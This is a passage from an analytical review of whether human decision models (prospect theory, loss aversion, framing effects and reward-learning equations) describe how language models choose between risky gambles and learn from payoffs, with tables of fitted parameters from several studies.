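| uncertain | 50% | 36% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

A value below 5% means that the model usually preferred even a stated 5% chance to one described by the word. GPT-5-Mini probably doesn't interpret "possible" as 4%. A simpler explanation is that it avoids vague odds when exact ones are available, as people often do. The method cannot distinguish avoiding vague odds from giving the word a low probability, since both lead the model to choose K.

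The researchers then replaced numbers in the 35 pairs with words of roughly matching value and refitted the equations. They did this in four rounds, replacing the numbers in option K in the first two series only, then in option K throughout, then in option U throughout, and finally in both options. For Qwen2.5-32B, σ stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, but λ ranged from 0.95 to 2.01. Mistral's λ fell to the lower limit of the search, 0.01, in two rounds and rose to 2.26 in another. Qwen2.5-7B's λ, which had been at the lower limit with numbers, reached the upper limit of 4 in all four rounds.

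The words made some fits worse and others better. With words in both options, Qwen2.5-32B failed both thresholds, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had failed with numbers, passed.

Some of this instability may come from the substitutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, "likely" replaced 30% and "almost certain" replaced 70%, because those words had about the right ratio. But an option that is "likely" to pay $40 and "almost certain" to pay $10 makes no sense, since only one of the two can happen. Llama's value for every word was also at least 31%, so no pair of words could reproduce odds of 10% and 90%. The closest pair had a ratio of about 26 to 74. The experiment shows that parameters fitted to numerical odds poorly predict choices described in words, but it is weaker evidence that a model's attitude to losses changed.

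### Nine models and even odds

Marks and Vollberg tested newer models in June 2026 and did not forbid calculation. Nine models each made 90 choices per run for 30 runs, with amounts between £0.20 and £12. A third of the choices were between a gamble that could win or lose money and getting nothing. The rest were between a gamble and a sure amount, with half involving only gains and half only losses. Every gamble had even odds.

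The table compares the fitted λ with how often each model gambled. The third column, calculated from λ and the fitted curvatures, gives the smallest gain for which the fitted equation predicts that the chooser will accept an even chance of losing £5.

| Chooser | λ | Gain needed to risk £5 | Gambled when average was higher | Gambled when average was lower | Gambled when averages were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
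| GPT-5-nano | 1.03 | £5.10 | >99% | <1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | £2.50 | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 | 73% | 21% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 | 32% | 23% | 11% |
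| People (1992 values) | 2.25 | £12.60 | – | – | – |

Prospect theory fit the choices of eight of the nine language models better than the alternatives did. The best-fitting version had separate curvatures for gains and losses for six of those models and a single curvature for the other two. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, declined most gambles whether or not they were good.

Seven of the nine models would risk £5 for a gain of £5.10 to £5.60, less than half the gain that the 1992 values imply people would need. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports almost no loss aversion in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, with a λ of about 1 in similar bets. If people's λ is really 1.07, however, a person would need a gain of only about £5.40, much like these models.

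A model's λ can also depend on what is in its context window. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered GPT-4o coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $10, and its λ was 1.09. Its λ rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of an analysis that reports a human λ of 1.96, and was 1.04 with an abstract that reports 1.07. Qwen2.5-72B's λ moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 with the 1.07 abstract to 1.17 with the 1.96 abstract. The prompt told both models to answer using only the information provided, so the shift may come more from following that instruction than from a change in how they value losses. Either way, the λ measured without an abstract would have mispredicted GPT-4o's choices when the prompt included the 1.96 abstract.

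### How winning and losing would feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how a win or a loss would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. These ratings are text that a model produces on request, and the researchers don't treat them as evidence of feelings. The ratings help show whether the value function that fits a model's choices also fits its other judgements about money.

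When each amount came in a separate prompt, the models' ratings curved far more sharply than the human value function. Kimi K2.5's exponent for gains was 0.20, so it rated a £10 win only about 1.6 times as high as a £1 win. Eight of the nine models also rated gains as stronger than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged about +50 for wins of £6 or more and about −26 for losses of that size. People in the original experiment rated gains and losses about equally.

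A model that chose by these ratings would seek out gambles with large gains, and its λ would be well below 1, but most of the fitted values are slightly above 1. Marks and Vollberg tested the link by putting each run's ratings into the choice equation. For GPT-5-nano, the resulting equation never performed significantly better than the equations based on money. For Kimi K2.5, using the ratings helped when they were in the prompt, but prospect theory fitted separately to each run did better.

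The curvature almost disappeared when GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in one list. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and they no longer rated gains as stronger than losses. Marks and Vollberg attribute this to comparison, since a model that sees £2 and £10 together can space its ratings to match the amounts. GPT-5-nano may instead have just copied the numbers, because in 25 of its 30 runs it rated every outcome at face value, with +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Better evidence for the comparison explanation comes from the runs that showed one amount at a time with the earlier ratings in view. The curves also straightened in those runs, though only partly.

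### Milder parameters or a flexible equation?

There are two possible explanations for the good fits. Language models may value gambles roughly as prospect theory describes, but with less extreme parameters than people. Or the equation may have enough free parameters to fit the choices of an expected-value maximiser with a few quirks.

Some improvements in fit in Marks and Vollberg's data look too large to be quirks. For Kimi K2.5, the expected-value rule has a pseudo-R² of 0.44. Adding curvature raises it to 0.63, and adding loss aversion (λ) raises it to 0.65. For Grok 4.3, the same steps raise it from 0.49 to 0.64 to 0.66. In both models, nearly all of the gain comes from curvature rather than loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory.

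But curvature can improve a fit even when it doesn't reflect how the language model values money. Suppose one coin toss wins £0.40 or loses £0.20, and another wins £12 or loses £6. Their expected values are £0.10 and £3, so under an expected-value rule with a single β, the second is 30 times easier to judge. A language model that can do arithmetic may accept both equally reliably. Lowering σ to 0.39, about the value fitted to Kimi's mixed gambles, while leaving λ at 1 reduces the ratio to less than 4. The equation then fits better, even though the language model accepts exactly the same bets. A low σ may therefore mean that the language model chooses as consistently when the stakes are small as when they are large.

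Ties cause a similar problem. In about a fifth of the choices, the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, and most models usually took the sure option. As in the stock-trading task, prospect theory can reproduce that preference, but so can a simpler rule that picks the higher expected value and breaks ties in favor of the sure option. Ties account for almost all of GPT-5-nano's departures from expected value, so the simpler rule describes its choices about as well as prospect theory does.

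The two explanations make different predictions about ties. With σ below 1, prospect theory predicts that a model will take the sure option when both options are gains and gamble when both are losses. A tiebreak in favour of certainty predicts the sure option in both cases. Marks and Vollberg's published rates combine the two kinds of tie, but anyone can use their public data to check each kind separately.

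Gambles with long odds would be an even better test, because even odds provide almost no information about probability weighting. Consider a choice between a 1% chance of $5,000 and a sure $60. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an expected-value maximiser takes the $60. A person with prospect theory's 1992 parameters takes the gamble, because it is worth about as much to them as a sure $186. If a language model consistently took gambles like this and insured itself against unlikely losses, it would be following prospect theory, and a tiebreak could not explain its choices.

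For now, the better explanation depends on the language model. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 mostly look like expected-value maximisers that prefer certainty when expected values are equal. The form of prospect theory seems most likely to carry over to Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.3. Its equation predicts little about the choices of Llama 4 Maverick or several of the small models that Wang and colleagues tested. Both studies measured fit on the same choices they used to estimate the parameters, so even their best results do not yet show that prospect theory predicts how these models choose when given a new kind of gamble.

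## Does a fit survive a change of wording or format?

Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to choices presented in one format, such as gambles with exact odds, but a deployed language model encounters the same risks in many formats. A trading agent may read "a 70% chance of a $100 profit" in an analyst's note, or it may see only a list of past returns. Parameters estimated in one of these formats are useful as a specification only if they also predict choices in the other.

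Two studies suggest that a fit might not survive a change of wording or format. Wang and colleagues' estimates of λ varied widely when words such as "likely" replaced numbers, and GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated sums of money almost in proportion to their size once Marks and Vollberg put all the sums in one list. Ge and colleagues tested format more systematically by keeping the gambles fixed and changing almost everything else.

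### Three pairs of gambles, 324 questions

Their experiment used only three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the sums were losses. Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options, and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They either stated the odds or showed a simulated history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. This gave 36 questions with stated odds and 288 with histories, and each model answered every question ten times. The 360 people answered six questions each. The 20 models were seven frontier models, seven open-weight ones and six snapshots from the training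 of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

On these questions, the frontier reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser, the conversational models stayed below 0.5, and neither kind chose much like people. People's correlation with the maximiser was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. The split between the two kinds of model remained when the prompt's opening words changed. Across three versions of the opening, the average correlation was 0.91 between two reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

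The order of the options explains part of the split, because it strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. A model that always chose the first option would have zero correlation with the expected-value maximiser, because each gamble comes first in half the questions.

The conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether the sums were gains or losses, though this result depends on an unusual measure. Ge and colleagues count a chooser as consistent if its preference reverses when gains become losses, as an expected-value maximiser's does. The classic human pattern reverses too. A group gets a perfect score if 20% take the $5,000 gamble when it is a gain and 80% take it when it is a loss, or if it splits 50:50 both times. A model that takes the sure option both times gets the worst possible score. The prospect theory equation that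 Ge and colleagues fitted always reverses its ranking of the options when gains become losses, so a very low score is a problem for prospect theory as well as for expected value.

### From stated odds to past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues call the similar difference in language models the description–history gap. All seven frontier models chose less like an expected-value maximiser, and more like people, when they saw histories instead of descriptions of the odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and very large for the four conversational models.

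The table shows how well a four-parameter version of prospect theory, with separate β values for gains and losses, predicted the choices in each format. The figures are correlations between predicted and observed choice rates.

| Chooser | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.58 |
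| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Ge and colleagues fitted each format separately, so the near-perfect scores for the reasoning models mean that the equation can describe their choices in either format. They did not test whether parameters fitted to choices from stated odds would predict choices from histories. The held-out questions also came from the same three pairs of gambles, so predicting them was easier than predicting choices between new gambles.

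Chance in the histories could explain some of the gap. An option with a 10% chance of $7 has about a 12% chance of paying nothing in all 20 draws, and a sensible chooser who saw that history would avoid it. But the reasoning models faced the same sampling and stayed predictable, so chance can't explain why the equation fits the conversational models so much worse. Limited context can't explain it either, because even 100 payoffs fill only a small part of DeepSeek-Chat's context window, and many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20.

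The fit to human choices fell by 0.26, similar to the drops for the conversational models, which were 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.32 for DeepSeek-Chat. But people's choices moved closer to expected value when they saw histories, while the language models' choices moved further from it. A cognitive model that captured how people respond to this change of format would therefore predict a shift in the wrong direction for the language models.

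### Mathematical training and written explanations

Three pairs of open models help show where the difference between reasoning and conversational models comes from. The two models in each pair belong to the same family, but one was trained for mathematical reasoning. The table gives the same correlations as before, with the conversational model first.

| Conversational / reasoning model | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
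|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct / Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.57 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.94 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct / Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 1.00 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference. The results with stated odds support this conclusion in all three pairs of models. With histories instead of stated odds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was barely more predictable than the conversational model it was paired with, so this training doesn't guarantee that a fit survives the change of format.

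The Olmo pair also complicates the explanation, because it shows that a model can evidently go through reasoning training and still end up choosing like a conversational model. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct started from an early snapshot of Olmo-3-7B-Think that already had a correlation of 1.00 with stated odds. After the first round of further training for Instruct, the correlation had fallen to 0.80. Comparing the pairs also doesn't separate the effect of what a model learned in training from the effect of the reasoning it writes before answering, a problem covered in a later section on training.

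Asking for an explanation was a poor substitute for reasoning training. Most conversational models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none, but a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the one-sentence explanation did. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, while Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved like the conversational models.

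The wording of the request may be partly responsible. Ge and colleagues asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a conversational model that writes its letter first has chosen before it does any mathematics. They acknowledge that they did not compare explaining before choosing with explaining afterwards. They also did not collect all the explanation types from people, so there is no human figure to compare with these shifts.

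### The same odds in different stories

The subject of a decision can change a model's choices even when the numbers stay the same. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models three options: a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three average 0.5 points. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a game or control of territory, and each scenario had one version about making gains and another about preventing losses. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and each ran every version 25 times.

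Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 for risk. The table shows how much the average score rose from the gain version to the loss version. Prospect theory predicts a positive number.

| Story | Lowest and highest change among the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Naval standoff | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
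| Company merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade restrictions | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In the championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when losing and 1% of the time when level. But all five were more cautious in the loss version of the career story. Payne argues that the models have learned human rules of thumb along with human language, and that which rules they use depends on the topic.

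The largest effect has a simpler explanation. In the gain version of the championship story, the score is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team trails by 15 points. A coach who cares only about winning should take a guaranteed lead in a tied game and gamble when far behind, even without distorting values or probabilities. GPT-4o's output justified the riskiest play in much the same way, as the only realistic chance of a comeback. The two versions describe different situations, so the change of +1.84 for GPT-4o is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

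Payne found no systematic difference between reasoning models and the others, which seems to contradict Ge and colleagues. This may be because the two studies used different kinds of gambles. In Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option always has a higher average, so a model can choose by calculating the averages. In Payne's stories, all three options have the same average, so the model has to choose on other grounds. o3 worked out the averages in around 85% of its military decisions and still took more risk in the loss versions of those stories.

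When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, all of o3's answers and 98% of GPT-4o's expressed indifference between the options. When forced to pick, both models chose the sure option every time, for gains and losses alike. This tiebreak in favour of certainty could also explain many of the good fits of prospect theory. However, o3's published answers assume that value equals points, which makes the three options equally good by definition.

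The models Payne tested are now old, and a newer one may be less affected by the scenario in which a gamble is described. When Mikaelson and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 even-odds gambles set in very different scenarios, it treated them all as numerical bets.

The language of the prompt can matter too, as the French results suggest. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two models' lottery choices differed more from people's when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English, even though Chinese was closer to the everyday language of the people in those datasets.

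### The same outcome in different words

A stricter test of wording changes only the description of the same situation. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four problems, in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares were at risk. In the problem about people, one program saves 200 for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss wording, 400 people die for certain under the first program. The six models answered without writing out their reasoning.

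All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The difference was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41 for GPT-4o, 60 for GPT-4o-mini, 62 for GPT-4.1, 69 for Qwen3 235B and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Prospect theory predicts a shift in this direction, so the form of the theory captures some of the models' behavior.

The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. Chandramouli and Gernand had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the six models, write two paraphrases of each problem that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Depending on the model, the difference between gain and loss wording varied by 7 to 50 points across the original and its two paraphrases. When the models could read up to four cards of further details, the difference fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the details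 counted against the gamble, so the drop for GPT-4.1 may reflect new reasons to avoid the gamble more than a weaker response to wording.

The advice models give may be similarly sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which seven models changed their recommendations in about a third of high-stakes cases, depending on whether the same probability was framed as a gain or a loss. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than direct reversals.

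People show the same kind of effect. Among 198 students who saw the four problems, the difference in decisions made after reading at most one card was 19 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 30. That is smaller than for any of the six models, but Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes directly. The students always saw the two gain problems first, and the loss problems were about different subjects, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of topic and order. *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* used a different kind of prompt and also found a larger effect in models, which were much more likely than people to be swayed by a preselected default option.

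### Missing noise and a claim about small changes

Language models may also differ from people in how much their choices vary when the question stays the same. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary for businesses, warns that language models lack the natural variability of human decisions and overreact to small changes in a situation. The underlying study, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), supports the claim about variability much better than the claim about small changes.

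In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, 40 people and 40 simulated participants per model sold items in 60 rounds of an auction. Each round, they set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell, from 0 to 100. The researchers used entropy to measure how varied the prices were in each round. The entropy was 5.08 bits for people, as varied as about 34 equally common prices. It was 1.43 bits for GPT-4o, equivalent to fewer than three prices, and about 2.9 bits each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or seven to eight prices. Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference to the main results.

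This entropy mixes disagreement between people with each person's own noise, as do the pooled human choices in Ge and colleagues' fits, so we can't use it to measure how noisy one person is. It does show that 40 copies of a language model are a poor substitute for 40 people, even when the prompts give the copies different ages, genders and fields of study.

The number of bidders changed from round to round, and the models reacted to this less than people did. People's average reserve price rose steadily from about 16 with one bidder to nearly 40 with ten. The models raised theirs as the number of bidders grew to four, then kept it between 20 and 26.

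The largest change came when Feng and colleagues told the models to be risk-seeking. GPT-4o's average price rose from 16 to 82, its share of items sold fell from 94% to 8%, and its average profit fell from 33 to 6. But an explicit instruction about risk is more than a minor change, and the human participants never received it. The paraphrases in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment are better evidence for Nanyang Technological University's claim, although they do not show that people would have reacted less to them.

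Examples of human choices made GPT-4o's prices more like people's than instructions did. When GPT-4o was given one person's first 30 rounds and asked to continue, its prices averaged about 27, the same as people's, with an entropy of 4.5 to 4.8 bits. Shuffling the 30 rounds hardly changed these figures. GPT-4o's prices therefore depended heavily on the contents of its prompt, and a cognitive model fitted to its choices without the examples would have described its choices with them badly.

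### Which misfits could extra terms repair?

Some of these failures are easy to describe mathematically. Suppose a model takes a gamble 95% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. Prospect theory has no term for position, so at best it predicts the average, 65%, and is wrong by 30 points in both orders. A researcher can add a constant b for the advantage of coming first:

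P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × [U(first) − U(second)] + b)))

The two choice rates then give a b of about 1.8. With b set to zero, the model would take the gamble 76% of the time, which is a better estimate of its preference than the 65% average. Adding b is worthwhile if the same value also predicts the effect of order on other gambles.

A similar constant could represent a preference for certainty, and some of the fitted β values suggest that the equation needs one. With stated odds, GPT-4.1's β for losses was 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed. Ge and colleagues interpret this as essentially random choice. But β would also fall to its minimum if GPT-4.1 tended to prefer the sure option for both gains and losses. To match those choices, the equation would have to reverse its ranking of the options, which would require a negative β, and the search doesn't allow one.

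The size of the errors can help distinguish random choice from a missing term. People's β for losses was also 0.01, but their mean squared error was only 0.004, a typical error of about 6 percentage points, so their choices between losses were close to 50:50. GPT-4.1's error was 0.050, or about 22 points. When GPT-4.1 was given histories, its error rose to 0.106, or about 33 points, whereas ten random 50:50 choices would typically miss by about 16. Much of GPT-4.1's behaviour was therefore systematic, but it depended on something other than the values in the equation. Ge and colleagues also tried a model based on regret, which compares what each option would have paid, but it fitted consistently worse than prospect theory.

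The effects of subject matter are harder to correct for. Adding one constant for sport and another for careers would describe Payne's results, but the constants would need opposite signs and different sizes for each model, and neither would predict choices in a story about medicine. The effects of paraphrasing are even harder to correct for, because two paraphrases with the same amounts, odds and gain or loss wording give the equation identical inputs. It must therefore make the same prediction for both, whatever its parameters. A researcher could average over many paraphrases and report the spread, which would at least give users a range to expect.

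In other cases the parameters have no stable values. With stated odds, GPT-4.1 had a β of 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses; with histories, it had 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. At a β of 0.01, the equation predicts almost exactly 50% for every gamble, whatever the values of σ and γ. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, σ rose from 0.84 to 48, with an interval of 23 to 198. At a σ of 48, a sure $3,500 would be worth less than a ten-millionth as much as $5,000, which is not a plausible preference about money. Adding a term for order or topic would be useful only if it made σ similar in both formats.

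## Do models of human reward learning describe language models?

Ge and colleagues presented each payoff history in full and then asked for a single choice. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about payoffs by making choices, so a person who never tries a new restaurant never learns what it is like. Psychologists describe this kind of learning with a short equation, which often fits language models too. But the fitted parameters differ greatly between tasks, and some of the best-known differences between people and language models may come from the equation's assumptions.

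### Three trials at two slot machines

The standard equation, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, keeps an expected reward V for each option. After a payoff r, it moves the expectation part of the way towards what happened:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the payoff and the expectation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the chooser corrects. The logistic rule from the gambling studies then converts the expectations into choice probabilities.

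Suppose two machines each pay 1 point or nothing. The chooser initially expects 0.5 points from each and has a learning rate α of 0.3 and a choice sensitivity β of 5.

| Trial | Choice | Payoff | Prediction error | New expectation, A / B | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.50 | 0.650 / 0.500 | 68% |
| 2 | A | 0 | −0.65 | 0.455 / 0.500 | 44% |
| 3 | B | 1 | +0.50 | 0.455 / 0.650 | 27% |

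With an α of 0.9, the expectation for A would have risen to 0.95 after the first trial and dropped to 0.095 after the second. When the learning rate is high, the expectation depends almost entirely on the latest payoff.

A language model's weights stay fixed during such an experiment. The software adds each choice and payoff to the context window, and the model rereads this record before its next choice. Unlike a person, who has to remember the payoffs, the model could in principle average all of them every time. Its fitted α therefore describes how strongly the recent lines of the record affect its next choice.

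Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted a version of the reward-learning model to the choices of Claude 1.3, an early language model. This version has separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected, which came out at 0.87 and 0.10. At those rates, one win raises an expectation of 0.5 to 0.94, and it takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. People show the same asymmetry in a milder form. In both people and Claude 1.3, the asymmetry reversed for the payoffs of the machine they had not chosen, and it disappeared when someone else made the choice.

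### Four decks of cards

The Iowa Gambling Task is a harder test because two of its four decks pay large rewards but lose money in the long run through larger penalties. The other two, C and D, pay less per card but make money overall. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 120 people and five language models play 80 rounds, with the decks reworded as treasure chests. They prompted the models to give reasons with every choice. All five models scored significantly higher than the people.

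Li and colleagues fitted a different equation from the standard one. Each round, it multiplies every deck's expectation by a number A, then adds the value of the new payoff to the chosen deck's expectation. They call A a learning rate, but a high A means slow forgetting, whereas a high learning rate (α) in the standard equation means fast updating. They also say that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did. Their equation implies the opposite, because people had the lowest A and so relied most on recent payoffs.

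The table gives median estimates. The second column, calculated from A, is the number of rounds a payoff takes to lose half its weight. β is converted from the study's consistency parameter.

| Chooser | A | Rounds to half weight | σ | λ | β | Good decks in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.13 | 71% |
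| o4-mini | 0.90 | 7 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 12 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 31 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.77 | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 119 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 97% |

The language models forgot more slowly than people and were far more sensitive to the size of a payoff. Here, σ measures that sensitivity. A payoff ten times larger counts only about twice as much with the human σ, but between six and nine times as much with the models' values.

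All the models except GPT-4o also had significantly higher loss aversion than people, the reverse of the usual finding for gambles with stated odds. This was partly because the human λ was so low. The median person weighed losses less than gains, although a minority with much higher values raised the mean to 1.10. A human λ of 2.25 estimated in one task evidently doesn't predict λ well in another.

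It is harder to compare how deterministic the choices are, because β multiplies expectations that grow at different rates. If a deck gave the same payoff every round, its expectation with the human A would level off at about 3.4 times the value of one payoff. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's A, it would exceed 60 times that value by round 80. Gemini could therefore choose much more predictably than people even though its β is almost the same.

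The final choices also differed in which kind of penalty was accepted, which the scores don't show. Decks C and D have the same average return, but D's penalties are rarer and larger. People split their choices between them about evenly. In the last ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took D 88% of the time and o4-mini took C 80% of the time, though both chose good decks at nearly the same rate.

Li and colleagues ran two other tasks. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see the odds, guess which colour of box hides a coin, and bet part of their score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 beat people, GPT-4o matched them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People bet more when the odds improved. The models changed their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their score at all odds, close to the 95% that maximises the expected score.

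Judging by the fit for this task, all five models exaggerated the odds more than people did. This does not establish how the models perceive probability, because the same parameter also controls how often a chooser picks the likelier colour.

When a player always picks the likelier colour, as an expected-value maximiser would, the parameter's estimate rises to its upper limit of 5. The models' medians were between 4.8 and 5.0.

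In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. Four of the models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. People's mistakes were mostly random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o4-mini more often kept applying the old rule after it had changed.

### Exploring at random and on purpose

Someone who always uses the machine with the best record is exploiting what they know, and may never find out that another machine is better. Exploration means trying the others. It can be random, which a low β describes, or directed at the options the chooser knows least about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separated the two by giving each option this score before applying β:

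expected payoff + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if chosen last time, otherwise 0)

A positive φ means that uncertainty attracts the chooser, and a positive ρ means that it tends to repeat itself.

The study used two experiments that other researchers had already run with people. One has two machines with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The other has four machines whose average payoffs drift over 300 rounds. Regret is the number of points lost compared with using the best machine every time. Arrows in the table show the change when a model reasoned before choosing or, for o3-mini, when it reasoned at high instead of low effort.

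| Chooser | φ, two machines | Regret | φ, four machines | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 11 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | 13 → 13 | −7.98 → −10.46 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | 11 → 16 | −6.06 → −2.76 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 11 → 17 | −4.42 → −3.46 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | 12 → 14 | −6.56 → −4.19 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
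| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | 20 → 16 | −4.19 → −2.93 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| UCB algorithm | 1.40 | 15 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

With two machines, reasoning increased directed exploration in all five models and made their choices less random. It didn't always improve the score, probably because ten rounds leave little time to benefit from what exploration reveals. With four machines, reasoning reduced regret in every model, in some cases to about the human level.

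Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning lost almost exactly as many points as people did, but its φ had the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the language models failed to direct their exploration effectively in this experiment. The last row of the table is a reason to doubt this, because UCB, a standard algorithm that explicitly adds a bonus for uncertainty, had the second-lowest fitted φ in the column.

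The likely explanation is that the equation assumes the chooser knows how the payoffs drift, so its uncertainty about a neglected machine keeps growing. UCB treats the payoffs as fixed, and the language models may have done the same, since their prompt mentioned uncertain rewards but no drift. A chooser attracted to uncertainty could then still get a negative φ because it measured uncertainty differently from the equation. The human estimate also depends on which terms the equation includes, falling from 0.88 to 0.16 when Zhang and colleagues left out the term for repetition. Their parameter-recovery test succeeded, but it simulated choosers with human-like parameter values, so it doesn't settle what the language models' values mean. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* provides better evidence that gathering information is a weak point for language models, since reasoning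 improved how they integrated evidence more than how they gathered it.

The two-machine experiment gives firmer support for the form of the equation. Zhang and colleagues tested the equation on participants and model runs that they had not used to fit it. When they added uncertainty and repetition to the equation, the typical probability it gave to the actual choice rose from 70% to 82% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 68% to 72% for people. For GPT-4o-mini without reasoning, it stayed at 68%, so the extra terms did not improve the predictions for that model.

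### When both options are equally good

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested how language models choose between two equally good options. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times in each of 200 runs. Each planet had a 25% chance of gold. The models could answer only with a single token, so they couldn't write out any reasoning first.

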